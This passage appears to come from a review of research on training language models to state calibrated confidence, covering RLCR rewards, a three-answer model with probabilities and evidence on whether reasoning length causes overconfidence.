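Damani and colleagues tried a warm-up for mathematics, using uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, and accuracy on new tasks dropped to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer to a non-mathematical question and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

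### Several answers with probabilities

A user who sees only one answer and its confidence score can't know what else the answer might be. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. In one example, the model assigns 40% to tuberculosis, 30% to pneumonia and 30% to bronchitis. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences.

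Puri and colleagues compared the three-answer model with three responses sampled from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the three-answer model gave 0.77 correct diagnoses per case, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary model, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. However, its first answer was correct less often (43% compared with 55%). Both models' first answers were very well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.01 and 0.02. On programming problems, the three-answer model was better on every measure, and its first program was correct 48% of the time, compared with 27% for the ordinary model.

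The three-answer model did worse on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, where the ECE of its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. The right answer was among the three only 27% of the time, so the confidences should usually have added up to much less than 1. Puri and colleagues found that the model still tended strongly to make them add up to 1, even after training. The model would have had to try low totals to learn that they earn a higher reward, a difficulty similar to the one with low confidence in single answers.

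### Reasoning length or reward?

Changing the reward wouldn't help if long reasoning by itself made good calibration impossible. On HotpotQA, RLCR's responses were longer and far better calibrated than RLVR's, but at about 250 tokens they were very short for a reasoning model, and Ma's team worked with thinking turned off.

The stronger evidence comes from models that reason for longer. RLCR lowered the ECE of Lee and Lee's distilled R1 model from 0.53 to 0.28 on non-mathematical questions, with slightly higher accuracy than RLVR. On the 2026 AIME, with a 10,000-token budget, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.23 after RLCR and 0.11 with the CalibSFT warm-up. A model can therefore keep a long trace and still state much better calibrated confidence, so trace length alone doesn't explain reasoning models' overconfidence.

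A reward for accurate confidence can correct overconfidence whatever caused it, so these results don't prove that the ordinary reward was the cause. Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA before any reinforcement learning, and the chat models in *Rewarding Doubt* were badly overconfident without any reasoning training.
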